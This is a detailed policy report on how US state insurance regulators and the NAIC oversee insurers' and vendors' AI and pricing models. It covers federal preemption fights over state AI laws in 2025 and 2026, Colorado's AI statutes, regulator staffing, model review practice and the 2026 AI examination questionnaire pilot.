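The registry would reduce repeated paperwork more than repeated review. Gablecrest would describe its controls once, but every state could still examine the roof score separately. In July, a Maryland regulator asked whether one state could see how others had responded to a vendor's filing, including any concerns they had raised. Lapham was not sure. The group had also not decided whether NAIC staff would judge the quality of a vendor's controls or only check that the documents were there. An NAIC team gives states technical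 advice on models when they ask, but each state makes its own decision.

### The case for direct authority

Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute asked regulators why registration should not be mandatory if it benefits both them and insurers. She expected many vendors to be unfamiliar with this kind of reporting and wondered what would persuade them to register. Lapham replied that insurers might prefer registered vendors, but acknowledged that the group might need to consider the question further.

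Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook, a consumer organization, was concerned that data aggregators with little experience of insurance might hold large amounts of personal information without the controls expected under the registry. Lapham said he expected registration to depend on having those controls, but acknowledged that the draft did not explain what would happen if a vendor lacked them. Under a voluntary scheme, a company with poor controls can decline to register. Ellsworth also asked who would test the connection between a vendor's system and an insurer's, since consumers often suffer when two companies blame each other for a fault.

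McKenney answered that alternatives would probably need a law in each state and might not produce uniform results, whereas regulators could set up a voluntary registry themselves. Regulators' limited authority over vendors also came up at a separate meeting on privacy, where Wes Bissett, a lobbyist for independent agents, suggested regulating vendors directly. Rhode Island's Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer asked how the NAIC could do that without authority over them, and Bissett said legislatures could grant that authority to attorneys general or insurance departments.

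Florida's commission shows that a state can do a great deal to oversee vendors without licensing them if its law controls which models insurers may use. This approach works where officials review rates. It would do little about models used to handle claims, or in states where insurers do not file their prices, and the argument for direct authority over vendors is stronger in those cases.

### When many insurers share a supplier

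An error in a shared model can harm consumers in ways that a review of any single insurer would miss. Suppose five insurers serve a town, and each uses a model that wrongly rejects 10% of sound roofs. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a homeowner with a sound roof is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If all five insurers buy Gablecrest's score and follow it, the chance is one in ten. An examiner would find the same 10% error rate at each company in both cases, but in the second, a homeowner wrongly rejected by one insurer would be rejected by all five.

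A shared error can also threaten solvency. If ten insurers of equal size estimate their claims costs with a typical error of 10%, some will guess too high and others too low, and much of the error cancels out across the market. The typical error in their combined estimate is:

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n]

Here σ is each insurer's typical error, n is the number of insurers and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With no correlation, the combined error is 3.2%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 7.4%, and if all ten insurers make the same error, it is 10%. In that case, the insurers could run short of money in the same year, and the guaranty funds that pay failed insurers' claims could face several failures at once. Using different models does not entirely remove this risk, because vendors may train them on the same data.

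A supplier can also stop working or become unavailable. In August 2026, Jim DeMarco of Microsoft told commissioners about a model that could no longer be exported from the United States, as an example of how governance itself can create systemic risk. Michael Yaworsky, Florida's commissioner, recalled that after large cybersecurity breaches in the health industry, regulators had struggled to coordinate across states because they lacked a common system for reporting breaches.

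A state can see part of this dependence. McKenney and a Nevada regulator said that insurers' use of particular vendors in rating and underwriting is already public in the states, so an official could compile a list of Gablecrest's customers from rate filings. But the list would omit models that insurers do not have to file and would cover only one state. An insurer's domestic regulator could ask the insurer about its suppliers everywhere, with questions like those in the NAIC's examination questionnaire, but would have to combine the answers with those other departments collect to see what competitors use.

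The registry would make this much easier because vendors would report which insurers had bought each product. It would miss any vendor that did not register. A company that supplies a general-purpose language model apparently would not count as a pricing or underwriting vendor just because an insurer built a tool on that model.

Putting the information in one place creates a security risk. A cybersecurity incident at the NAIC in the summer of 2026 raised concerns about its planned portal for insurers to report breaches, and Yaworsky asked for a security review before the project went ahead. A registry holding trade secrets from many vendors would need at least as much protection as the portal.

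Regulators could not measure concentration well even with a complete customer list. One insurer might use Gablecrest's score to give a 2% discount on a few new roofs, while another might use it to decide whom to insure. Regulators would also need to know what share of premiums and coverage decisions depends on each supplier's output. The July draft does not ask vendors or insurers to report this.

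## The dispute over federal preemption, 2025 and 2026

While the NAIC was working out what it could ask of vendors, Congress and the White House were considering whether states should regulate AI at all. In 2025, House Republicans tried to pass a federal statute that would preempt, or displace, state AI rules. President Trump then put pressure on the states by executive order. Neither effort was aimed at insurance, and neither appears to have displaced a state insurance rule as of early December 2026.

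### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems." The last term covered insurers' generalized linear models, because it included any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision.

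The NAIC wrote to Senate leaders in June that the definition would cover even spreadsheet calculations, and that regulators might lose the power to review tools for pricing, underwriting and claims. It asked the senators to drop the moratorium or exempt insurance.

The threat to ordinary rate review was probably smaller than the NAIC suggested. The House text exempted requirements in generally applicable laws that treated AI and comparable systems alike, and the ban on unfairly discriminatory rates applies to any pricing method. But the definition of covered systems was so broad that few comparable systems fell outside it, so insurers and regulators could have argued for years about which rules the exception protected. Rules written specifically for models, such as Colorado's governance regulation for insurers, were more vulnerable to preemption.

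Parts of the insurance industry sided with the regulators. PIA (2025), an association of insurance agents, urged the Senate to reject the moratorium. The American InsurTech Council, an insurance technology group whose members might have gained from lighter rules, asked Congress to exempt insurance from any limit on state AI regulation, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025).

Supporters in the Senate tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, and then by proposing to shorten it to five years. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025, by a vote of 99 to 1. When congressional leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill late that year, the NAIC repeated its objections in a December 4 letter. The president signed an executive order a week later.

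### Executive Order 14365

The White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs federal officials to act against state laws until Congress passes one.

| Who must act | Instruction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days |
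| Commerce Department | List state AI laws it considers onerous | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for part of the remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allows | 90 days |
| All agencies | Consider making discretionary grants conditional on a state not passing or not enforcing such laws | None |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list |
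| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" | 90 days |
| White House advisers | Draft a law that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

The advisers may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on a state's own purchases of AI. The order allows more exemptions but does not mention insurance.

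### Can the order reach state insurance law?

An executive order cannot cancel a state statute on its own. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that a president's power to act must come from Congress or the Constitution. The order requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law," so the task force would need some other legal basis for a suit. The order suggests three grounds on which the task force could, for example, sue Colorado over its 2021 statute on insurers' use of outside data.

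The first ground is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Courts sometimes strike down state laws on this ground even when Congress has not acted. But Congress declared in the McCarran-Ferguson Act that its silence does not bar states from regulating insurance, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice in *Prudential Insurance v. Benjamin* (1946). This ground is therefore weak against a law governing insurance sold within the state.

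The second is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. The NAIC's letters apply the three McCarran-Ferguson conditions to a moratorium. The same conditions apply to an agency's rule, which gets its force from an Act of Congress, and Colorado's statute meets all of them:

1. A general federal law on AI or deceptive practices does not specifically relate to insurance.
2. Colorado enacted its 2021 statute to regulate the business of insurance.
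3. Applying the federal law would stop Colorado from enforcing the statute.

The state law therefore prevails. The FTC's authority is also limited because McCarran-Ferguson applies the FTC Act to insurance only to the extent that states do not regulate it.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act does not protect state insurance laws from a federal statute that specifically relates to insurance. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a federal law allowing national banks to sell insurance in small towns met this test and so overrode a Florida statute. A federal AI law that listed insurance among the decisions it covered might also meet it, so the explicit exemption requested by the NAIC would add to existing protection. The Act also does not protect a state's general AI law that covers insurers, because the state did not enact that law to regulate insurance.

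The order's third ground is that a state law is "otherwise unlawful," which includes violations of the Constitution. McCarran-Ferguson is no defense to those violations. In *Metropolitan Life v. Ward* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Alabama's main justifications for taxing out-of-state insurers more heavily failed under the Equal Protection Clause. An equal protection challenge is the most serious risk for Colorado's 2021 statute, whose definition of unfair discrimination starts with worse outcomes for a protected group.

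McCarran-Ferguson does not prevent federal funding conditions either, because a state may keep its law and give up the money. The insurance department would not usually be the agency losing the grant, but a governor who wanted the money might press the commissioner to hold back on regulation.

### The fight over Colorado's general AI law

The order singled out a different Colorado law, Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The companies using the systems also had to run risk management programs and assess the systems' impact every year. Insurers subject to the 2021 statute counted as complying with the 2024 law.

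Colorado's legislature postponed the start date of the state's AI Act from February to June 30, 2026. In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued, alleging that the law would force it to promote the state's ideological views, according to *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (Mealey's). The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. It argued that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to PPC Land (2026), this was the first time the federal government had joined a suit against a state AI law.

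A magistrate judge paused enforcement three days later at the request of both sides. HR Dive (2026) reported that the order gave xAI 28 days to renew its challenge after Colorado adopted rules or a new law. No court had yet ruled on the equal protection argument.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14. Federal pressure does not fully explain the rewrite. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* notes that Polis had released proposed language the month before the pause, and the legislature had already delayed the original law before the president signed his order.

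Colorado's replacement law drops the risk programs and annual assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision. Someone who gets an adverse result is entitled to an explanation within 30 days, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable." Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that many of the industries likely to use such systems are exempt and that individuals cannot sue.

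Insurance is one of the exempt industries, although the exemption does not cover an insurer's decisions about its own employees and job applicants. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* treats insurers subject to the 2021 statute as compliant in their insurance business. A home insurer is subject to that statute, so it need not send the new explanation to a customer it rejects, even though the state's governance regulation does not yet cover home insurance. But a title insurer must send one, because the 2021 statute exempts it. The bill also lets the insurance commissioner write notice rules for insurers, which could close the gap.

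Vendors may be more affected than insurers. A developer must tell the companies using its system about its intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations. The exemption covers insurers and their affiliates, so an independent company that sells life insurers a risk score would apparently have to give them this documentation. The NAIC's draft framework would collect similar information, but only through a voluntary registry. The law would not apply to most vendors working for health insurers, because it exempts organizations covered by the federal health privacy act and their contractors.

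The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* describes business groups' complaints about the tight schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's suit could still delay the law.

### What federal agencies and Congress did in 2026

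The FTC issued only a proposed statement, almost four months after the order's deadline. The FTC (2026) argued that companies may deceive consumers if they distort an AI system's outputs toward undisclosed ideological goals. It said that a law such as Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." By then, Colorado had replaced its law. Public comments closed on July 31.

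An agency can use a policy statement to tell companies how it reads a statute, but the statement does not bind courts. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the FTC that the agency "cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced." EFF also argued that the FTC's proposal violated the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate.

The theory still matters for insurance because a remedy for proxy discrimination changes a model's output on purpose. In the earlier car insurance example, the discrimination-free price for a small car was $500 instead of $440. Federal officials could describe a state rule requiring the higher price as a demand to alter a truthful output. But an insurer that charges $500 does not tell the customer anything false. States have long moved prices away from insurers' best predictions, for instance by banning the use of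 credit scores in pricing.

Congress did not settle the dispute. The administration released a legislative framework urging lawmakers to preempt state laws that conflict with its policy. In June, two House members, one from each party, published a draft bill that would bar states from regulating AI development (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) described "withering criticism" of the draft from key members of both parties.

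A ban on state regulation of AI development would threaten insurance law less than the 2025 moratorium did, because states mostly regulate how insurers use models. The boundary between development and use would be hard to draw for an insurer that builds its own models. If a state insurance department asked how the company had chosen its training data, the company could reply that the question concerned development.

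States kept legislating in the meantime. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that lawmakers had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, with Republicans among the sponsors. Many of the bills were narrower than Colorado's original law. By mid-June, Levy had found no sign that the White House had withheld money from a state or sued one, although the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit.

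### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A less visible change, Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, may affect insurance customers more. It directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, and it directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued the main federal rule of this kind for insurers in 2013. The rule interpreted the Fair Housing Act, which HUD and several courts have applied to home insurance. Under the rule, a plaintiff must first show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The company must then prove that the practice serves a substantial, legitimate interest. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. New York's 2024 letter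 to insurers has a similar structure, but it requires the insurer to search for a less discriminatory alternative itself.

Insurers' trade associations sued in 2013, arguing that the rule was incompatible with pricing by risk. A federal judge in Washington struck it down in 2014. The next year, the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but that plaintiffs must show the challenged policy caused the disparity. HUD wrote a version more favorable to insurers in 2020, but another court blocked it before it took effect. HUD restored the original approach in 2023. The judge who had struck down the rule in 2014 then upheld it against a challenge by NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association. In January 2026, HUD proposed to delete the rule and leave the question to the courts.

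Deleting the rule would not end private suits, because the Supreme Court based its decision on the statute. But plaintiffs would lose HUD's detailed test and probably its help investigating complaints.

Policyholders already had trouble suing over insurance prices. In *Ojo v. Farmers Group*, a Black homeowner in Texas challenged an insurer's use of credit scores under the Fair Housing Act. The Texas Supreme Court found in 2011 that state law allowed race-neutral credit scoring even if it had a racially disparate impact. The McCarran-Ferguson Act blocked the federal claim because it would have impaired that state policy. McCarran-Ferguson can therefore protect insurers from federal civil rights law and also protect states from a federal moratorium.

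In *Humana v. Forsyth* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed federal claims that do not conflict with a state's insurance law or frustrate its policy. Federal disparate impact law therefore mattered most in states that neither permit nor forbid the challenged practice. Customers there could lose the most from the federal retreat, because their insurance departments are the least likely to test for disparate impact. Even Colorado and New York, which have gone further than most states, have no binding test in force.

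### One national rule or fifty

The White House bases its case for a single rule on cost and consistency. It argues that 50 sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups, which have fewer lawyers than established companies, and that some states impose their policies beyond their borders. The problem is real for a company selling one scoring model to insurers in forty states. An older argument, which Brookings reported in 2009, is that a single agency could attract specialists more easily.

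Consumers have their own reason to want a federal rule. State insurance laws cannot regulate self-funded employer plans or Medicare Advantage, so only Congress can give people in those plans the protections that California gives its residents with state-regulated insurance.

On the other side, the NAIC's leaders, including Jon Godfread of North Dakota and Scott White of Virginia, argue that states already have procedures for reviewing insurers' models and can adapt them to local markets. PIA's chief executive, Mike Skiados, credits state regulators with responding quickly to new risks. Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council warned that restraining state regulators now, while AI is changing how insurers price and sell policies, could jeopardize consumer protections. Regulators moved quickly against price optimization, but Colorado's five years without a discrimination test make Skiados's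 claim hard to accept as a general rule.

The federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 would have provided few of the benefits that supporters of national regulation expect. Neither the moratorium nor the executive order would create an agency able to review an insurer's pricing model. The Treasury has had a Federal Insurance Office since 2010, but Congress gave it no general power to supervise insurers. If Congress displaced state rules without creating a federal supervisor, a company would save the cost of complying with fifty regulators, but its customers would have no federal agency to review its model in the states' place.

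## Staff, expertise and enforcement

No federal agency reviews insurers' models, so state employees and a shared team at the NAIC do. Regulators have surveyed insurers about AI in four types of insurance, but much less is public about state insurance departments' ability to check what insurers tell them.

### What insurers reported

The most detailed of the four surveys covered health insurance. On October 31, 2024, sixteen states sent it to insurers with more than $250 million in annual premiums nationwide and to others with a large share of the market in one of those states. The states used their legal authority to examine insurers' conduct, so the companies had to answer. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* (DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues) reports that 84% of the 93 participating companies were already using AI. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence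 (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) puts the share at 92% when it includes companies that planned to use AI or were exploring it. The 92% figure is the one comparable with the results of the car, home and life surveys.

These percentages are not directly comparable because the life and health surveys counted generalized linear models (GLMs) as AI and the car and home surveys did not. Life insurers had the lowest share, 58%, even under the broader definition.

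Of the 76 companies selling individual health policies, 52 were using, planning to use or exploring the use of AI to approve prior authorization requests. Only nine said the same about denying requests. Unlike the earlier surveys, this one also included several questions about testing.

| Question to health insurers | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do you test the data used in modeling for bias? | 59 | 25 |
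| Do you test algorithmic outcomes for bias? | 63 | 21 |
| Do you use statistics to infer protected traits? | 32 | 52 |
| Do you audit your models? | 59 | 25 |
| Do you document unfair discrimination in your models? | 53 | 31 |

At least 31 companies said they test outcomes for bias but do not infer protected traits. Some may have race recorded in medical or administrative data. Others may test only for traits they already know, such as sex.

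Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Elsewhere in the survey, at most 20 companies said they used data to infer race or other missing values, compared with the 32 above, though the two questions may have concerned different purposes. Nearly 92% said they had governance principles modeled on the NAIC's, but for prior authorization, only 61% said they had adopted practices for telling consumers what data they used and how to challenge errors.

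A company could also truthfully answer "yes" to a question about bias testing after testing one model once. The states had agreed not to use the answers to judge legal compliance, which gave insurers less reason to hide problems but limited what regulators could do about a worrying answer. The insurance lawyer Scott Kosnoff says in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* that regulators most want "to get smart about how insurers are using AI." Twelve states have since begun testing a questionnaire for individual insurers.

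### How many people the states have

Insurance departments employed 10,857 people in 2021, only 11 more than the year before, and had combined budgets of $1.625 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *5 biggest state insurance department budgets* (2021). California had more than 1,400 employees. The New Hampshire Insurance Department's *The 173rd Annual Report* (2024) counts 91 full-time and two part-time positions. A small department can still have expertise. New Hampshire's Christian Citarella, for example, chaired the NAIC's actuarial task force in November 2025.

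These employees do much more than review models. The NAIC (2023) reported that 5,965 insurers were based in the United States in 2022 and that the departments received 282,567 official complaints and 1.5 million inquiries that year. That is about 26 complaints per employee, and the staff also handle licensing, solvency work and rate review. States could afford more staff if their legislatures chose to pay for them. The states collected $32.7 billion in revenue from insurance in 2022, about 20 times the departments' combined budget a year earlier.

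The totals do not show how many employees can assess a predictive model, and there appears to be no public national count of the departments' data scientists. Some states may depend on a single person. The NAIC (2025) says in a draft manual for its model reviewers that states often sign up for its help as a contingency, for example in case their modeling expert resigns.

State departments may struggle to keep such people because of pay, though the available figures allow only a rough comparison. The departments' total spending in 2021, including offices and computers, was about $150,000 per employee. The NAIC (2025) budgeted $109.4 million for salaries and benefits in 2026 for a staff of 576, or about $190,000 each. Inflation explains some of the difference, and neither average shows what an actuary or data scientist earns. But an NAIC job probably comes with higher pay and benefits than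 a typical state job, and insurers and technology companies compete for the same specialists.

### How a reviewer checks a pricing model

Rate filings are often partly confidential, so Perez and Kloese (2026), two actuaries on the NAIC's model review team, invented one to show what reviewers look for. Their paper, *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*, describes a 40-page filing for a car insurance generalized linear model (GLM) with 30 deliberate problems. They fitted the model to a million made-up records with 12 useful variables, such as driver age and prior claims, and 100 random ones. They kept three of the random variables and labeled them as purchases of Fender guitars, Coldplay tickets and actuarial seminars.

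A reviewer would work through the filing roughly as follows:

1. **Data.** The reviewer checks where each variable comes from and how complete it is. In this filing, the purchase data were missing for 30% of customers.
2. **Choice of variables.** The reviewer asks how many variables the insurer tried. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five of 100 random variables will look predictive by chance. An insurer that reports only the winners hides this problem.
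3. **Explanation.** The reviewer looks for a plausible link between each variable and claims. The invented insurer wrote that people who buy Coldplay tickets "often make poor decisions." Because rate laws generally do not require a causal link, a weak explanation may justify more questions but not a refusal.
4. **Validation.** The insurer should compare the model's predictions with claims it held back when fitting the model. The invented insurer used the claims it had fitted the model to, which makes almost any model look good.
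5. **Prices.** The reviewer compares the factors the model indicates with those the insurer proposes to charge. This insurer charged customers whose purchases were unknown as if they had all bought Coldplay tickets.

The reviewer then sends the insurer a list of objections. The insurer answers them or changes the filing, sometimes more than once, before the department decides.

The treatment of missing data in the fifth step resembles a real dispute. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's insurance department told other regulators in November 2025 that insurers were putting customers in an "unknown" class whenever a vendor returned no data, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025). A vendor might return no data because a name was misspelled or its computer was down. In one filing, the vendor could not provide a score for 45% of policies, but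 the insurer still proposed to use the score to set prices.

Giving customers without a score a factor of 1.00 can amount to a surcharge. Suppose a new score earns most customers a discount, so the average factor is 0.90. To collect the same total premium, the insurer raises its base rate by about 11%. A customer without a score gets the increase and no discount. Pennsylvania recommended using the average factor instead, and only where an "unknown" class is valid. If a vendor cannot score a large share of customers, the state would reject the variable. If the share is moderate, the insurer would have to ask customers for the missing information or tell them what was missing.

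Other regulators agreed that the practice was a concern but did not agree on a common rule. Missouri's representative thought it highly unlikely that the task force could settle on one response, and Nevada's thought existing laws were sufficient. McKenney warned that handling the issue one filing at a time drains regulators' resources. Another participant said that some states were catching such problems while others "do not have the manpower."

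### The NAIC's shared reviewers

The NAIC began building its model review service in 2018 to help states that lack specialists. A state that signs a confidentiality agreement can request reviews for free. Its staff first check a shared database to see whether another state has already had the model reviewed. If not, they collect the insurer's documents and submit a request, and the NAIC team replies within two business days with a date for its report. The state decides what to do about the filing, and the NAIC's reviewers do not write objections to the insurer or recommend accepting or rejecting a model.

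The NAIC team also does not test whether a model has a disparate impact or whether its variables correlate with a trait the law forbids insurers to use. A state that relies on the team because it has no modeling expert will therefore learn whether a model is statistically sound, but not whether it disadvantages Black drivers.

The team has to ration its time. These were the main limits in the June 2025 draft of its manual, which the task force adopted in revised form that November:

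| Matter | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Whose models | The 20 largest insurance groups, and vendors licensed or operating in at least ten states, with some exceptions |
| New models per state | Two a month |
| States with short legal deadlines, often 30 days | At least four places a month kept open for them |
| Insurers' answers to objections | Review within 30 days, as a goal |

Two a month is 24 new models a year, compared with Pennsylvania's roughly 7,000 property and casualty rate filings. The service can cover only a small part of a large state's work, although many of those filings may contain no new model and the database lets many states use the same report. The NAIC does not publish the list of participating states, and it does not appear to publish the number of reviews or how long they take. Reducing turnaround time was a priority in 2025, according to the NAIC's *2025 annual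 report*.

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, an industry group, objected to choosing insurers by size. It argued that large companies can hire skilled modelers, while a smaller one may lack the resources to build its model well. It suggested also considering complaint rates and the quality of a company's risk management. The NAIC's rule makes sense if the aim is to cover as many customers as possible with each review. However, a poor model filed by a small insurer in a state with no specialist might get no expert review.

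Allstate asked to be told when the NAIC team was reviewing one of its filings and to see the resulting report, so that it could correct similar filings elsewhere. Only regulators see the reports, so an insurer learns of a problem only through a state's objections.

Expanding the team would raise an old question about the NAIC's role. In comments on the 2026 budget, the mutual insurers' association NAMIC warned that building national expertise in data analysis and actuarial work could make it unclear whether the NAIC supports regulators or acts as one. The NAIC replied that its purpose is to support state regulation, not replace it. The 2026 budget added 17 positions across the whole organization.

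### Software and training

Regulators also hope that AI can make up for some of the missing staff. In NCOIL's *Atlanta Dialogue Minutes* (2026), a regulator told state legislators that departments needed help from machine learning to examine filings. Perez and Kloese tested the idea by giving four language models their invented filing and questions based on the NAIC's checklist for GLMs. They then rewrote the questions to cover problems the models had missed and repeated the test.

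| Model | Problems found in round 1 (of 30) | Problems found in round 2 (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini | 5 | 10 |
| GPT | 2 | 14 |

The second round probably overstates the models' ability, because Perez and Kloese, unlike a reviewer facing a real filing, already knew which problems to ask about. But the test used models available by January 2026, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones. Perez and Kloese concluded that a language model probably should not review a filing on its own but could "absolutely" assist, for example by summarizing filings thousands of pages long. They suggested repeating the test as new versions appear and training a confidential model on the NAIC's own reports.

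The NAIC's team already uses Microsoft's Copilot to extract basic information from filings and write code. In August 2025, the NAIC gave a few states CLARA, a tool that helps officials find language in insurance contracts and check it against state rules.

Somebody in each department still has to judge the results. The NAIC runs a Predictive Analytics Book Club for regulators, with talks on topics such as fairness in telematics and how modeling techniques compare. In March 2026, more than two years after the NAIC adopted its model bulletin, its data scientist Dorothy Andrews spoke to regulators about putting it into practice through governance, documentation and oversight, according to the NAIC. The NAIC's proposed 2027 budget includes online training and credentials for financial examiners. Such courses can help examiners ask better questions, but they are unlikely to teach a licensing specialist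 how to find flaws in a random forest model.

### Few visible penalties

There appears to be no public national list of fines, orders or examination findings about insurers' algorithms. The law firm Holland & Knight, writing for Mondaq in 2025, saw no significant enforcement of the model bulletin or similar state guidance. That is partly because a department that penalized an insurer over a model would cite the law on rates, claims or trade practices instead of the bulletin, and the order might never mention AI.

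Regulators can also correct a price before anyone pays it. In October 2025, Pennsylvania's insurance department refused to approve a proposal to set the rate for an "unknown" territory more than 1,000% higher than the rate for a known one. The department had to raise the issue three times before the insurer removed the rate and won approval. Customers benefited, but a count of fines would not include the case.

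Such corrections could explain a lack of penalties in car and home pricing in states that review rates in advance, but not in claims handling or life underwriting, where insurers usually do not have to file their models. Journalists, not regulators, brought Cigna's PxDx system to public attention.

Finding no violations is also weak evidence of compliance when regulators examine few models. Suppose a department picks 20 models at random, checks them perfectly and finds nothing unlawful. The true share of unlawful models could be as high as 14%, because at that rate a sample of 20 would contain no unlawful models about 5% of the time. If examiners catch only half of the unlawful models they check, the share could be as high as 28%. Even a perfect examiner would not know which models to count as unfairly discriminatory in a state that has not decided how to test for unfair discrimination, such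 as Colorado.

### What outsiders cannot see

Confidentiality makes it hard to tell whether penalties are scarce because insurers comply, because departments fix problems quietly or because nobody notices the problems. States often publish final examination reports but generally keep the working papers confidential. Each company's answers to the health survey are also confidential because the states used their examination powers to collect them. The NAIC's standard agreement on model reviews requires the NAIC to resist outside requests, including subpoenas, for a state's confidential material unless the state consents or a court orders disclosure.

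Insurers have a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. A competitor could copy a pricing model from a detailed review, and companies may be more candid if their answers stay private. But confidentiality rules also prevent researchers from checking whether reviewers catch serious errors, or whether one department misses what another finds.

Without exposing any formula, departments could publish how many models they reviewed, how many factors insurers withdrew after an objection, and why. Texas and the District of Columbia went further when they published racial gaps in credit scores and premiums.

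## The 2026 pilot of a common AI examination questionnaire

Outside rate filings, a state insurance department usually learns about an insurer's models only by asking. In July 2025, the NAIC's working group on AI released the first draft of a standard questionnaire, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began piloting it with insurers in March 2026. By early December, the NAIC did not appear to have published the results or a final version.

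### Five drafts in fourteen months

*A Look At NAIC's Proposed Tool For Evaluation Of Insurer AI* (Pruitt, Wilson-Bilik and Bloomstone, 2025) dates the tool's first draft to July 7, 2025. According to a summary of the NAIC group's work that summer, the group wanted the tool to help regulators judge an insurer's financial risk, spot harm to consumers, assess the company's controls and find out what types of data it used.

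Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, introduced version 2.0 of the questionnaire in November, according to NAIC minutes (2025). That version, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*, was also meant for officials who review products and policy forms. Later drafts mention only examinations and financial analysis, the monitoring of an insurer's finances from its reports. Officials who review rate filings can still ask about models under their own powers, but the common questionnaire is no longer designed for them.

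Insurers wanted a shorter questionnaire. ACLI, the life insurers' trade association, asked in its comments, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), for a "targeted, streamlined, outcome-focused framework" that would protect confidentiality. The working group went through the comments line by line on December 7. JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup* reports that the session focused on the document's purpose and scope and on the first of its four exhibits. Dzurec's *Wrapping Up the Year at the Fall NAIC Meeting* reports that the group made no definitive decisions. Regulators still committed to a pilot in 2026, despite heavy criticism from trade groups, according to Hilton in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

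| Version | Date | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | July 2025 | Public comment until September 5 |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | Line edits due December 2 |
| 3.0 | Planned for early 2026 | Intended for the pilot |
| 4.0 | Spring 2026 | The version that states tried out |
| 5.0 | August 31, 2026 | 30 days of public comment planned for September |
| 6.0 | Planned for October 2026 | 14 days of public comment |
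| 7.0 | Planned for November 2026 | Possible adoption |

The working group renamed the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" in the summer of 2026 to reduce confusion about its purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the tool is not a certification program, a rating system or a new insurance law.

### How twelve states used it

California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin took part in the pilot, according to meeting papers from the NAIC (2026). New York and Texas did not. Florida's participation shows that a department can question insurers about AI without first issuing the model bulletin.

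Nathan Houdek, Wisconsin's commissioner and the group's chair, told regulators in August that some states had added the questions to market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned, while others had sent them separately, outside the usual examination process. The document also lets states use the questions in financial analysis, though Houdek did not mention any that had. Each state could change the questions or add its own.

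States mostly approached their domestic insurers, and state officials exchanged information in weekly calls, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026). Focusing on domestic insurers was a sensible way to limit duplication during a trial, since each company has only one domestic regulator.

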